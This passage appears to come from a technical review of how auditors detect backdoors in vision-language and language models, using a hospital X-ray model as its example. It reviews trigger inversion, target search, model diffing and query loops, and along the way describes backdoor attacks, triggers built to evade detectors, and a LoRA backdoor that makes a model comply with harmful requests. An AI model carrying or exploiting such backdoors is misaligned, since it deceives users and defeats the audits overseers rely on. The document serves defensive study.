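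Some attacks combine a change to the image with a change to the question. Dual-Key and VL-Trojan both use an optimised patch, which Dual-Key pairs with a fixed word and VL-Trojan with a short string of letters. If every poisoned example contains both parts, the model can learn to respond to just one of them, which in these tests was nearly always the text. An auditor therefore may not have to guess both parts to find the trigger.

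The benchmark then added training examples that contained only one part of the trigger and kept the normal answer. These taught the models, with varying success, to react only when both parts were present. The table gives the refusal rates for three attacks, including a simplified version of MABA, the redesigned trigger from Liang and colleagues.

| Trigger | Model | Text part only | Both parts | Text part only, after extra examples | Both parts, after extra examples |
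|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and noise patch | LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Word and noise patch | Qwen | 99.8% | 100% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| VL-Trojan | LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| VL-Trojan | Qwen | 100% | 100% | 5.8% | 98.4% |
| MABA | LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 92.8% |
| MABA | Qwen | 100% | 99.8% | 7.3% | 100% |

The image part alone produced refusals on at most 0.1% of inputs. It contributed more when the target output concerned the picture's content. In the test where the model had to call a car a banana, Dual-Key succeeded on LLaVA 22.6% of the time with the word alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both.

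*BackdoorVLM* attributes the imbalance to a general tendency of VLMs to rely more on text than on images. The model may also be taking a shortcut. Either trigger is enough to predict the target during training, so a model that has learned the word doesn't need to learn the patch. The word gives the language model the same vector every time, while a patch in varying surroundings gives a less consistent signal. Longer training supports this explanation. Over five passes through the data, the patch became more effective when it was the only trigger used in training, so the model was able to learn it. But when the patch was paired with a word in training, the patch alone still had almost no effect.

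An auditor can't tell from either explanation what would happen with a stronger image trigger. None of the four two-part attacks used a pattern that covers the whole image, as Blended does, and Blended worked well by itself at the same poisoning rate.

### Where should an auditor search?

An auditor who searches only text can still find a backdoor with a two-part trigger if the text part works alone. The extra training examples may prevent this. With them, VL-Trojan's jailbreak backdoor on LLaVA worked 99.3% of the time with both parts, 0.1% with the text alone and never with the image alone. An auditor who tested 1,000 suspicious strings and 1,000 suspicious patterns separately would probably find nothing, even if both parts were on the lists. Testing every combination would take a million tests.

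Because of cross-modal activation, knowing which modality the contractor used for tuning doesn't tell an auditor which inputs can set off the backdoor. The audit therefore has to cover both text and images, including the language model of a product whose users only send it images. The hospital's fixed question might tempt an auditor to skip text, but the experiments with altered photographs show why that is a mistake. The image route would matter much less if the auditor searched text thoroughly enough to find the trigger word, since both routes lead to the same backdoor. No practical search of text is that thorough.

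The shared space might also help the auditor. Vectors, unlike text, can change gradually, so an auditor with the weights could follow gradients towards a vector that changes the model's answers, then look for words with similar vectors. AMDET, a detector covered in the next section, searches in embedding space. But *Under the Skin* doesn't test whether an auditor could find an unknown text trigger this way, so its results only make the idea plausible.

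The single vector that set off the backdoor in Gemma-3 is encouraging because it suggests that an auditor may sometimes have something compact to find. The phrase triggers are less encouraging, since their vectors often did nothing when placed among the image's vectors. The attacker's search also had a large advantage over an auditor's because it started from the trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran a search that aimed for the target output instead of the trigger's vector. This is closer to an auditor's position, though it still required knowing the target output. It found working pictures for three of the eight models.

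Even a successful search may not indicate a backdoor, because a search with so much freedom may also find a vector that makes a clean model refuse. In a fair test of the hypothesis, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger or the target would run the same search on backdoored models and on clean models tuned for the same job. The testers would then count how often the search led back to the real trigger word, and how often it produced an equally convincing vector from a clean model.

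## Can an auditor recover a hidden trigger from the weights?

An auditor doesn't know the trigger or the target output, unlike the attackers who altered photographs to set off text backdoors, who already knew the trigger or at least the target. Auditors usually address this with trigger inversion, in which they assume a target, search for an input change that makes the model produce it, and repeat the search for other possible targets. They need the weights because the search follows the model's gradients.

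### How the search developed

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Suppose a classifier sorts X-rays into ten findings. The auditor picks one, say "healthy chest", and starts with a random pattern t and a mask m. The mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, so an X-ray x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.

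An optimiser adjusts m and t until the classifier calls nearly every X-ray healthy, while keeping the mask's total as small as possible. The auditor repeats this for the other nine findings and compares the masks. In a clean model, it should take a large change to make the classifier give every X-ray the same finding. A backdoor reduces the change needed for one finding, so that finding's mask may be far smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse flags a model with such an outlier.

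The method assumes that the trigger is a small patch, that it works on every image, and that the target is on the auditor's list of classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show that it can miss a backdoor when the target is not on the list. They planted a backdoor in an image encoder, using a picture of the digit one as the target, and built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which had no class for the digit one, scored 1.23 and 1.49 and passed, although they used the same backdoored encoder.

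Their own detector, DECREE, doesn't need a list of targets. It relies on a trigger making the vectors of unrelated images nearly identical. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between random pictures from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but the same pattern raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE looks for the smallest patch that has this effect and flags the encoder if that patch is unusually small. (The printed formula minimises the part of the image that survives, which would give the largest patch, but the text makes clear that the smallest is intended.) Feng and colleagues report high accuracy on 444 encoders, but they considered only fixed triggers that work on images of every class.

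A search over only images or only text can miss a trigger that needs both. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) searches for the image and text parts together, in models that answer questions about pictures by choosing from a fixed list. These models use an object detector to pick out regions of the picture, then combine their feature vectors with the question. Searching for a patch in the picture itself failed because the detector might not select the region with the patch, and even when the researchers forced it to, it passed on too little signal to guide the search.

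TIJO adds one learned vector to the features of every image region instead of changing the picture itself, and searches for trigger words at the same time. Words can't change gradually, so at each step it uses the gradient to estimate which word in the vocabulary would help most, and swaps that word in. It repeats this joint search for every possible answer and keeps the answer that was easiest to reach.

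On two-part backdoors, TIJO achieved an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.6 for earlier methods that search one modality. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But TIJO assumes that the object detector is clean. It also needs models already known to be clean or backdoored to learn what a suspicious result looks like. Sur and colleagues used 320 of them for the two-part triggers, and a hospital has no such collection of X-ray models.

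*SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) also describes a joint search. TIJO searches for two halves of a trigger, while SEER searches the shared embedding space of a CLIP-type model for an image trigger and the text it leads to, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the target beforehand. The paper reports a detection rate above 92%, which is hard to use without the false alarm rate.

| Detector | What it examines | Trigger it looks for | What the auditor must list |
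|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Image classifier | Small patch | Possible classes |
| DECREE | Image encoder | Small patch | Nothing |
| TIJO | Question-answering model with fixed answers | Words plus a change to image features | Possible answers |
| SEER | CLIP-type model | Image trigger | Nothing |

### Searching a prompt-tuned model

DECREE would find nothing if the supplier did not change the encoders. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who adapts a CLIP-type model with CoCoOp, a kind of prompt tuning. A small added network computes a few vectors from each image, which go in front of every class name in the text encoder's input. The supplier trains only this network.

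The attack they focus on, BadCLIP, uses a faint pattern over the whole image as its trigger. The pattern barely changes the image's vector, but it makes the small network produce nearly the same prompt vectors for every triggered image. These prompt vectors change the text vectors so that the model picks the target class.

CLIP-Inspector needs the weights, a list of candidate classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the buyer's field. For each candidate class c, it adds the same faint pattern δ to all the images. If l_c(x + δ) is the similarity between an altered image and class c, the search adjusts δ to maximise the average of

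l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ), where k ranges over all the other classes.

This is the margin by which class c beats its strongest rival. Each pixel may change by at most 4/255, or four levels on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, which is too little for a person to notice. The search takes about 32 steps per pass through the images. On BadCLIP models, patterns found this way worked 91.1% of the time for the true target, compared with 81.5% for patterns found using the standard classification loss.

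The detector then records how often each pattern works on images kept out of the search, and the average loss during the search, which is low when a pattern was easy to find. It standardises both figures across the classes by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The score for class c is

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c).

It standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. In one backdoored model, the pattern for the target class worked on 94.7% of images, and the best pattern for any other class worked on 28.5%. In the clean model for the same task, no pattern worked on more than 34%.

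The threshold of 2 looks too low to separate clean models from backdoored ones by itself. If the scores of 50 classes followed a normal distribution, about two-thirds of clean models would have at least one class above it. But the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* gives an average highest score of only 0.74 for clean models, against 5.3 to 6.1 for the four kinds of backdoored model. The likely explanation is a rule in the supplement, missing from the formula, that invalidates a score if the rebuilt trigger works on fewer than half the images. An auditor who programmed only the formula might get many more false alarms.

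The number of classes also limits the score, because the highest of n standardised values can't exceed √(n − 1). That limit is 7 for 50 classes and 3 for ten. For a model that only chooses between "pneumonia" and "healthy", the limit is 1, so CLIP-Inspector could never flag the model. A hospital could add unrelated descriptions to the list, since a CLIP-type model accepts any text, but nobody has shown that the score would still work.

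### What CLIP-Inspector got right and wrong

Jindal and colleagues tuned five models on each of ten public image collections, one clean and four with different backdoors. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models (94%) correctly, flagging 38 of the 40 backdoored models and passing nine of the ten clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would have scored 80% on this set, and ten clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely.

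CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, against 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for the later Pixel Backdoor, which minimizes the number of pixels changed. Both older methods are designed for triggers confined to few pixels, but three of the four attacks alter the whole image. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 140 classes across the 50 models, while CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged three. Jindal and colleagues did their own adaptation of the older methods to prompt-tuned models, so a specialist in those methods might have got better results from them.

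The hospital would also care which class the detector names. In the class-by-class results, CLIP-Inspector found the true target in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. It seems to have flagged one satellite-image model for the wrong class, which still counted as a correct verdict.

All three wrong verdicts involved models for specialised images. One was a false alarm on a clean model that tells aircraft types apart, and the other two were missed backdoors in a texture model and a satellite-image model. Jindal and colleagues explain that the classes in these collections are hard to separate, so the target class stands out less. The clean models' accuracy on classes left out of the tuning supports this, at 32% for aircraft, 50% for textures, 48% for satellite images, and at least 69% for every other collection.

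They also argue that a model this weak would not be worth backdooring. This is unconvincing for the satellite images, because the clean model was 91% accurate on the classes it was tuned for. The satellite collection also has only ten classes, which limits how far any score can rise. Chest X-rays are specialised too, and the differences between findings can be slight, so the hospital's case may be closer to the three failures than to the 47 successes.

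The number of search images mattered more than the kind. For BadCLIP, patterns found with general photographs worked 95.3% of the time, and patterns found with images from the model's own field worked 98.6%. With 100 photographs instead of 1,000, the average success rate fell to about 60%, and for a model of human actions it fell from 84% to 1%.

But Jindal and colleagues say the search succeeded with unrelated photographs because BadCLIP's trigger carries over well between kinds of image. The small patch planted in OpenFlamingo using paintings worked on few photographs, so a search that used only photographs might have missed it. An auditor with access to the hospital's X-rays should run the search on those too.

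### Is the recovered pattern the real trigger?

CLIP-Inspector's search usually finds a different trigger from the attacker's, one that exploits the same shortcut. The search can change each pixel by at most 4/255, while Blended, one of the four attacks, changes some pixels by at least 40/255. CLIP-Inspector still flagged all ten Blended models. It also found the target in eight of the ten models with WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a pattern.

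A recovered trigger can work better than the attacker's original. The SIBA attack alters only about 3% of the pixels, and in one model its trigger succeeded on 38% of images from classes outside the tuning data. The pattern that CLIP-Inspector found for the same model worked on 93% of its test images. A backdoor that looks weak when tested with the original trigger may therefore still show up clearly in a search.

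A repair experiment gives better evidence that the recovered pattern and the original trigger share a shortcut. Jindal and colleagues tuned the backdoored models further on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered pattern. The original triggers' average success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. It fell only to 52.7% when the images carried random noise instead, and to 47.0% when they carried a pattern recovered for the wrong class. An auditor without the original trigger couldn't make this measurement and would have to rely on the pattern's own behaviour.

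The recovered pattern may look nothing like the trigger. If the trigger were a grey square, for example, the auditor's search might return a barely visible haze. The hospital therefore can't simply look for the recovered pattern in the contractor's training images.

Jindal and colleagues did not test semantic triggers, which are meaningful objects or concepts, and they note that nobody had demonstrated such an attack on CLIP models. Attacks on generative VLMs have used a red balloon or a traffic cone as the trigger. A change of 4/255 per pixel can't draw a pacemaker on an X-ray, but it might still activate the same shortcut in the model that a pacemaker would. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector found eight of ten backdoors designed with the detector in mind, or seven if their 50% rule applies to every model. Designing the backdoors this way also made them less reliable.

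### Searching for a text trigger

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible triggers of just two tokens, and an optimiser can't move gradually from one to the next. Lyu describes trigger inversion as popular in vision and says the methods for language are less mature.

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by searching for a vector that need not belong to any word. Their detector, AMDET, examines the text encoder of a CLIP-type model. It looks for backdoors that make the encoder turn any sentence containing the trigger into the vector for the attacker's target. If the target is "cat", the encoder represents every such sentence as though it were about a cat.

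AMDET relies on an effect called feature assimilation. A text encoder produces a vector for each token in a sentence, and in a triggered sentence these vectors become unusually alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. The cause seems to be attention. Tokens in an ordinary sentence attend mostly to a marker that opens every sentence, but in a triggered sentence they attend mostly to the trigger, and its content dominates their vectors. As a model learned a backdoor during training, the shift in attention and the assimilation increased together.

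The search inserts a free vector v after the opening marker in 4,000 ordinary sentences, then adjusts it to minimise

L(v) = L_assimilation + λ · L_deviation + γ · L_anchor.

- The assimilation loss falls as the token vectors within each sentence become more alike.
- The deviation loss falls as the output moves away from what the sentence gave without v.
- The anchor loss falls as the output moves away from what an anchor model, such as the official CLIP release, gives for the same sentence with the same v.

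The paper sets the weights λ and γ to 0.1 in one place and to 1 in another, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the published code.

When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor loss, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models. The anchor loss steers the search away from vectors that affect the base model in the same way, since fine-tuning can't have introduced those. Like any comparison with an anchor model, it depends on the base model being clean.

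Finally, AMDET examines the shape of the loss around the vector v it has found. It computes the loss on a small grid of points around v, laid out along two perpendicular directions, and estimates the curvature at each point from a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives. If both eigenvalues are positive, the surface curves upwards at that point like the inside of a bowl. The surface tended to be a smooth bowl for backdoored models and irregular for clean ones. AMDET flags a model only if at least 80% of the eigenvalues are positive and the vector also causes strong assimilation and deviation in nearly all the test sentences.

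Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the bowls to the attacker's training, which explicitly optimised the backdoor feature, whereas in a clean model the feature comes only from the search. This is not a strong argument, because AMDET finds v by minimising the same loss in both cases, and either search could end at a minimum. The curvature test relies on the pattern they observed, so it could fail on models tuned differently.

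### How well AMDET did

The experiment used 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. The backdoored models covered three families of encoder, two ways of planting the backdoor, and triggers from 1 to 15 tokens long. The detector's average F1 score was 89.90%. F1 combines recall, the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged models that are backdoored. The table gives the range over the two kinds of attack.

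| Text encoder | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.7–91.7% | 87.3–87.7% |
| LongCLIP | 94.7–98.0% | 87.9–88.3% |
| SigLIP | 78.7–79.7% | 100% |

AMDET missed about one in five backdoored SigLIP models but raised no false alarms on that family. On the other two families, the precision figures imply that it flagged about 13% of the clean models, assuming the clean models were split equally among the three families.

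The 13% false-alarm rate may not apply to a hospital's model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made all 1,800 clean models by tuning the encoders on one subset of COCO, so they are closer to one experiment repeated many times than to 1,800 different cases. None was tuned on radiology reports, which repeat the same phrases and might change an encoder's attention even without a backdoor. The false-alarm rate in any other domain has not been measured.

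The source of the sentences used for the search mattered much less. Recall on CLIP stayed above 92% whether the sentences came from image-generator prompts, COCO or ChatGPT. When attackers trained backdoors to suppress the assimilation effect, AMDET still found at least 96% of them, although the attackers in this test didn't try to defeat the curvature check.

AMDET and CLIP-Inspector are both designed to find a fixed trigger that works on nearly any input, and each searches only one modality. Neither transfers directly to a generative VLM, which has no short list of classes and can express the same target in many sentences.

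### Clean models that also have triggers

AMDET needs its curvature test because the search can succeed on clean models too. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found a vector that behaves much like a planted trigger. They put the vector into prompts for an image generator, which drew almost the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that mislead a clean model on many inputs.

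Neural Cleanse found a pattern that sent over 99% of images to the chosen class on a clean prompt-tuned model, as it did on the backdoored versions. TIJO's word search is adapted from a method for finding triggers that occur naturally in clean language models.

A working trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it, so the detectors also look for a contrast, such as one class standing out from the rest or a difference from the base model. These contrasts are matters of degree. In a test on CLIP, raising AMDET's curvature threshold from 60% to 90% increased precision from 63% to 78% but reduced recall from 100% to 90%. No setting fully separated the planted triggers from the natural ones.

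A natural trigger is still a weakness that an attacker could use, but it calls for a different remedy. If the weakness comes from the public base model, the hospital won't fix it by hiring another contractor to tune the same base.

### Following up a suspicious result

The auditor can first try the recovered pattern on the base model. If it works equally well there, the tuning didn't introduce it, and the cause is either a natural weakness or a backdoor in the base model. If it works only on the delivered model, the tuning introduced it, possibly by accident, as with the clinic whose machine prints a grey square.

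Comparing the contractor's model with other fine-tuned models would help separate these cases. Someone the hospital trusts could fine-tune the same base model several times on similar X-rays, and the auditor could run the same search on each copy. If the copies yield patterns as strong as the one in the contractor's model, there is little reason to suspect the contractor. A much stronger pattern for one class in the contractor's model would be hard to explain by the fine-tuning task alone, unless the contractor's data had some peculiarity that the copies' data lacked.

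The target may be more informative than the trigger, because a pattern that turns any X-ray into "healthy chest" is more worrying than one that leads to a label nobody would act on. CLIP-Inspector identifies the target class. AMDET returns only a vector, which no user could type, but the output that vector produces can indicate the target. On CLIP, this output was on average 86% to 88% similar to the real trigger's output. On SigLIP, the similarity was only about 50%, so an auditor would have a much vaguer idea of the target.

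The computing time is manageable. CLIP-Inspector scans 50 classes in under an hour on one data-centre processor, and AMDET takes about five or six minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card. A set of X-ray models fine-tuned without a backdoor is harder to obtain, because making them requires the kind of data and expertise that the hospital hired a contractor to supply.

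## How can a model that writes free text be checked?

CLIP-Inspector searches class by class, so it needs a list of possible targets, which a generative VLM doesn't have. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token sentences, and many of them would suit an attacker who wants sick patients declared healthy. The target could also be an omission instead of a particular sentence. For example, a backdoor could make the hospital's model leave out any mention of fluid but otherwise describe each X-ray accurately, so that no two triggered answers are alike.

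Even if the target is guessed correctly, finding the trigger is still hard. In language models, the quantity that a trigger search minimises changes so sharply that the search often fails to converge, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Some words also push a model towards the target without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which favours a "positive" verdict, so a detector has to exclude such words. In the hospital's case, "routine check-up, no symptoms" might push a model with no backdoor towards a healthy report.

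Some recent detectors for language models still search for triggers this way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists CSO-LLM, a 2026 detector, among those that need to know the target or go through a list of candidates. Other detectors try to work without such a list.

### Searching for the target

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the target rather than the trigger. Suppose the contractor's target is "Healthy chest, no follow-up needed." During tuning, the model learns to predict each word of that sentence partly from the trigger and partly from the words just before it. If an auditor supplies "Healthy" as the first word of the answer, the model may therefore complete the sentence even without the trigger.

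BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to each of a range of ordinary prompts. The continuation usually depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that sequence as a target, scores its consistency, and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9. The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes scans of three closed OpenAI models.

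*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises BAIT's published results as an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six kinds of attack, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT assumes that a backdoor makes the model produce a fixed target sentence. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it failed to flag a backdoored model that gave a different harmful answer to each request. It also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the input instead of by any word, although it raised no false alarms on the clean models there.

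All of these tests used text models. An image trigger should matter less to BAIT than to most detectors, because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. An auditor could vary the X-rays as well as the questions and look for an answer that stays the same. But radiology reports are full of stock phrases. A clean model given "The lungs" may well continue "are clear" for most patients, and that kind of consistency is a sign of a backdoor in BAIT's test. Using only X-rays with visible disease would help, since a clean model should then not use the phrase. This version of the method is untested.

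### Recovering a trigger from what the model memorised

Fine-tuned models can sometimes reproduce their training examples word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to look for triggers without knowing the target. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in stages:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model write what follows. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
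2. It groups the outputs by the strings they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, and scores how far the model behaves as if a trigger were present.

The score combines three signs. A trigger should make the output more predictable, and it should make the output differ from what the model writes without it. The third sign is that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. If A_ij is the attention that prompt token i gives to candidate token j, averaged over several layers, the scanner computes

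L_attention = β · (mean of A_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j),

where β is a weight, and a low value counts as suspicious. AMDET relies on the opposite pattern, strong attention to the trigger, so an auditor can't carry either sign over to a new kind of model without checking it first.

Recovering part of the trigger can be enough for the scanner to work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, any single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. The method requires the model's files but no base model or further training.

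AI News, a trade outlet, reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that the company has not yet explored multimodal models.

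Two other groups tested whether backdoored models readily reproduce their triggers and found little evidence that they do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 texts from each of their backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared than in the base model's texts. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th, even in a model with the same trigger and fixed reply that Bullwinkel and colleagues had used. Neither group ran the full scanner, and each used its own sampling method, so these results don't refute Microsoft's. They do suggest that failing to find a trigger in a model's outputs is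 only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The hospital's main obstacle is that the model writes only text. It might output the poisoned reports but can't output the grey square, and a "healthy chest" report looks the same whether it came from a poisoned example or a clean one. The scanner would be more useful against a trigger word, including one that an altered image can set off.

### Comparing models from two suppliers

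A hospital could order the same model from two contractors and look for inputs that the two models treat differently. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector based on this idea and describes it as the first to detect backdoors effectively in multimodal language models.

The detector measures how differently the two models represent a set of n images. For each model, it builds an n × n table K that records how similar the model's internal vectors are for every pair of images, after centring. It then compares the tables using centred kernel alignment:

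CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖² · ‖K₂‖²),

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries and ‖K‖² is the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models see the same pattern of similarities, even if they have different designs. The detector searches for a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, that lower the CKA and make a model produce the target. In the deepest layer examined in CLIP, the measure was 0.795 for clean models and 0.314 for backdoored ones.

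Finally, the auditor tunes both models further on a small set of clean data. If the recovered trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the detector classifies the model as backdoored. This step is meant to separate planted triggers from ordinary weaknesses, and it reduced false alarms. But it could miss a backdoor that survives further tuning, as some do.

The evidence on generative VLMs comes from two models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and two attacks, VL-Trojan and Shadowcast. The main comparison used only LLaVA, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each attack. The detector found 90% to 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged up to 10% of the clean ones. In smaller tests on MiniGPT-4, it found 80% of the models backdoored with VL-Trojan and 90% of those with Shadowcast, without false alarms.

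The paper's text reports 100% detection for all the designs tested, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but its own table contradicts this. One reported rate, 92.5%, is impossible for a single run on ten models, so the percentages may be averages over repeated runs. The paper's claim to be first is doubtful, because the same comparison includes an adapted version of SEER that found 80% to 85% of the backdoored LLaVA models.

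A more basic problem is that, for generative models, the formula that guides the search contains the attacker's target output, so an auditor who doesn't know the target can't compute the formula. It also seems to have a sign error. The search is supposed to make the two models differ as much as possible, but the printed formula adds their difference to a total that the search minimises, which would make them more alike.

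Wang, Liang and colleagues assume that both suppliers train on the customer's data, with settings the customer prescribes. The hospital's contractor used its own collection of X-rays. A second contractor would use a different one, so the two models would disagree for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its base

Model diffing compares a tuned model with the base model it came from. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several versions of it on text backdoors. The most successful starts by subtracting the weights:

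ΔW = W_delivered − W_base.

It does this for the matrices through which each layer passes its results on to later layers. A standard decomposition then splits the difference into parts in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is the internal pattern that the layer now responds to most strongly, u₁ is what the layer adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. To interpret u₁, the method estimates how a small change in that direction would affect the model's final choice of words, which gives a ranked list of words. If the tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

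One study planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from 2026, and trained one of them in two ways. It also made a version of each that was trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, for 12 cases in all. In 11 of them, the weight comparison ranked a word that names the backdoor's behaviour in the top ten. In the other case, the backdoor made the model criticise one public figure, and the best such word came 20th.

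Two other comparisons use the same models. One measures how the models' internal signals differ on ordinary text, and the other identifies words the tuned model has become more likely to write. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, out of 72,558, for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales.

| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Internal signals | Output probabilities |
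|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 13,983 | Below 8,000th |
| Weights rearranged without changing behaviour | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Tuned only in matrices that the weight comparison ignores | 261 | 4 | 1 |

Each method failed on at least one version, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both methods that read the weights and methods that observe the model on ordinary text. They did not try a backdoor that combined the two kinds of evasion.

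The ranks overstate how well all three methods would work in an audit, because the experimenters knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice something odd. "Whale" is easy to notice in a general-purpose assistant, but an attacker targeting a model tuned on chest X-rays would want words like "clear" and "healthy", which honest tuning would also push up the list. The experimenters also poisoned a large share of the data, 20% to 50%. With 1% poisoned, the largest parts of ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate task.

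These experiments used only text prompts. In a model that also takes images, the backdoor could be in a part that the method can't read. If the contractor planted it by tuning only the vision encoder, as in one of the *BackdoorVLM* tests, ΔW is zero throughout the language model. The auditor could subtract the encoder's weights instead, but an encoder doesn't output words, so there is no direct way to turn its changes into a list of words. The auditor could still compare the two models' answers on ordinary X-rays, but this would fail if the backdoor didn't affect those answers.

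### Reading an adapter directly

If the contractor delivers a LoRA adapter as a separate file, the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base weights, because the product BA is already the change to each matrix. With r = 8, each change has at most eight parts, few enough for an auditor to read them all, whereas full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands of parts. The auditor still needs the base model to translate the parts into words. If the contractor has merged the adapter into the weights, the auditor also needs the base model to recover the change.

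Petrowitsch and colleagues included one LoRA backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger word was present. The model complied with 73% of such requests with the trigger and 5% without it. No single word names compliance, so they looked for words associated with refusing, such as "unethical" and "illegal". The weight comparison ranked one of these words first.

But that result is not evidence of a backdoor, because the refusal words ranked just as high in the weights of a control model. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. The method correctly found that the tuning concerned refusals, but it couldn't distinguish a model that refuses every harmful request from one that stops refusing when the trigger is present.

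The weights can also help identify the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that take in information and ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had made the matrices respond to it. The LoRA backdoor's trigger ranked first out of 72,558 words, but it also ranked high in the control, which was trained on the word equally often without learning a backdoor. The ranking therefore gives the auditor a list of candidates much shorter than the whole vocabulary, and the auditor has to test each one by putting it in ordinary prompts and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

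An earlier method, Watch the Weights, instead checks whether incoming requests activate the changed directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests on LoRA and other backdoors, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. Because the method checks requests rather than models, it can help only when the trigger is used.

Other detectors learn from models' weights to classify them as clean or backdoored, but like TIJO, they need a large collection of labelled examples. The LoRA experiments described here all concern text. An image patch isn't in the vocabulary, so ranking words wouldn't reveal it. An auditor might rank a large set of image patches in the same way, but there are far more possible patches than words in any vocabulary, and the set would have to include something close to the grey square.

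### Using queries alone

A hospital that can only send inputs and read answers has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain tested one that requires very little skill. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They reasoned that a model's answers drift towards the data it was tuned on and may eventually contain a trigger.

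The loop was tested on six language models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each tuned to produce labels such as "data breach" in response to certain requests. Starting from 20 prompts for each model, it set off the backdoor in five of the six models, from 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt (19.2%). Repeating the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one combination, where the prompt was about lost credentials, the subject of most of the poisoned examples.

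The loop also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, and flagged the backdoored version only once. In both false alarms, the conversation had turned to surveillance and the test matched that word. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off in the same data, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

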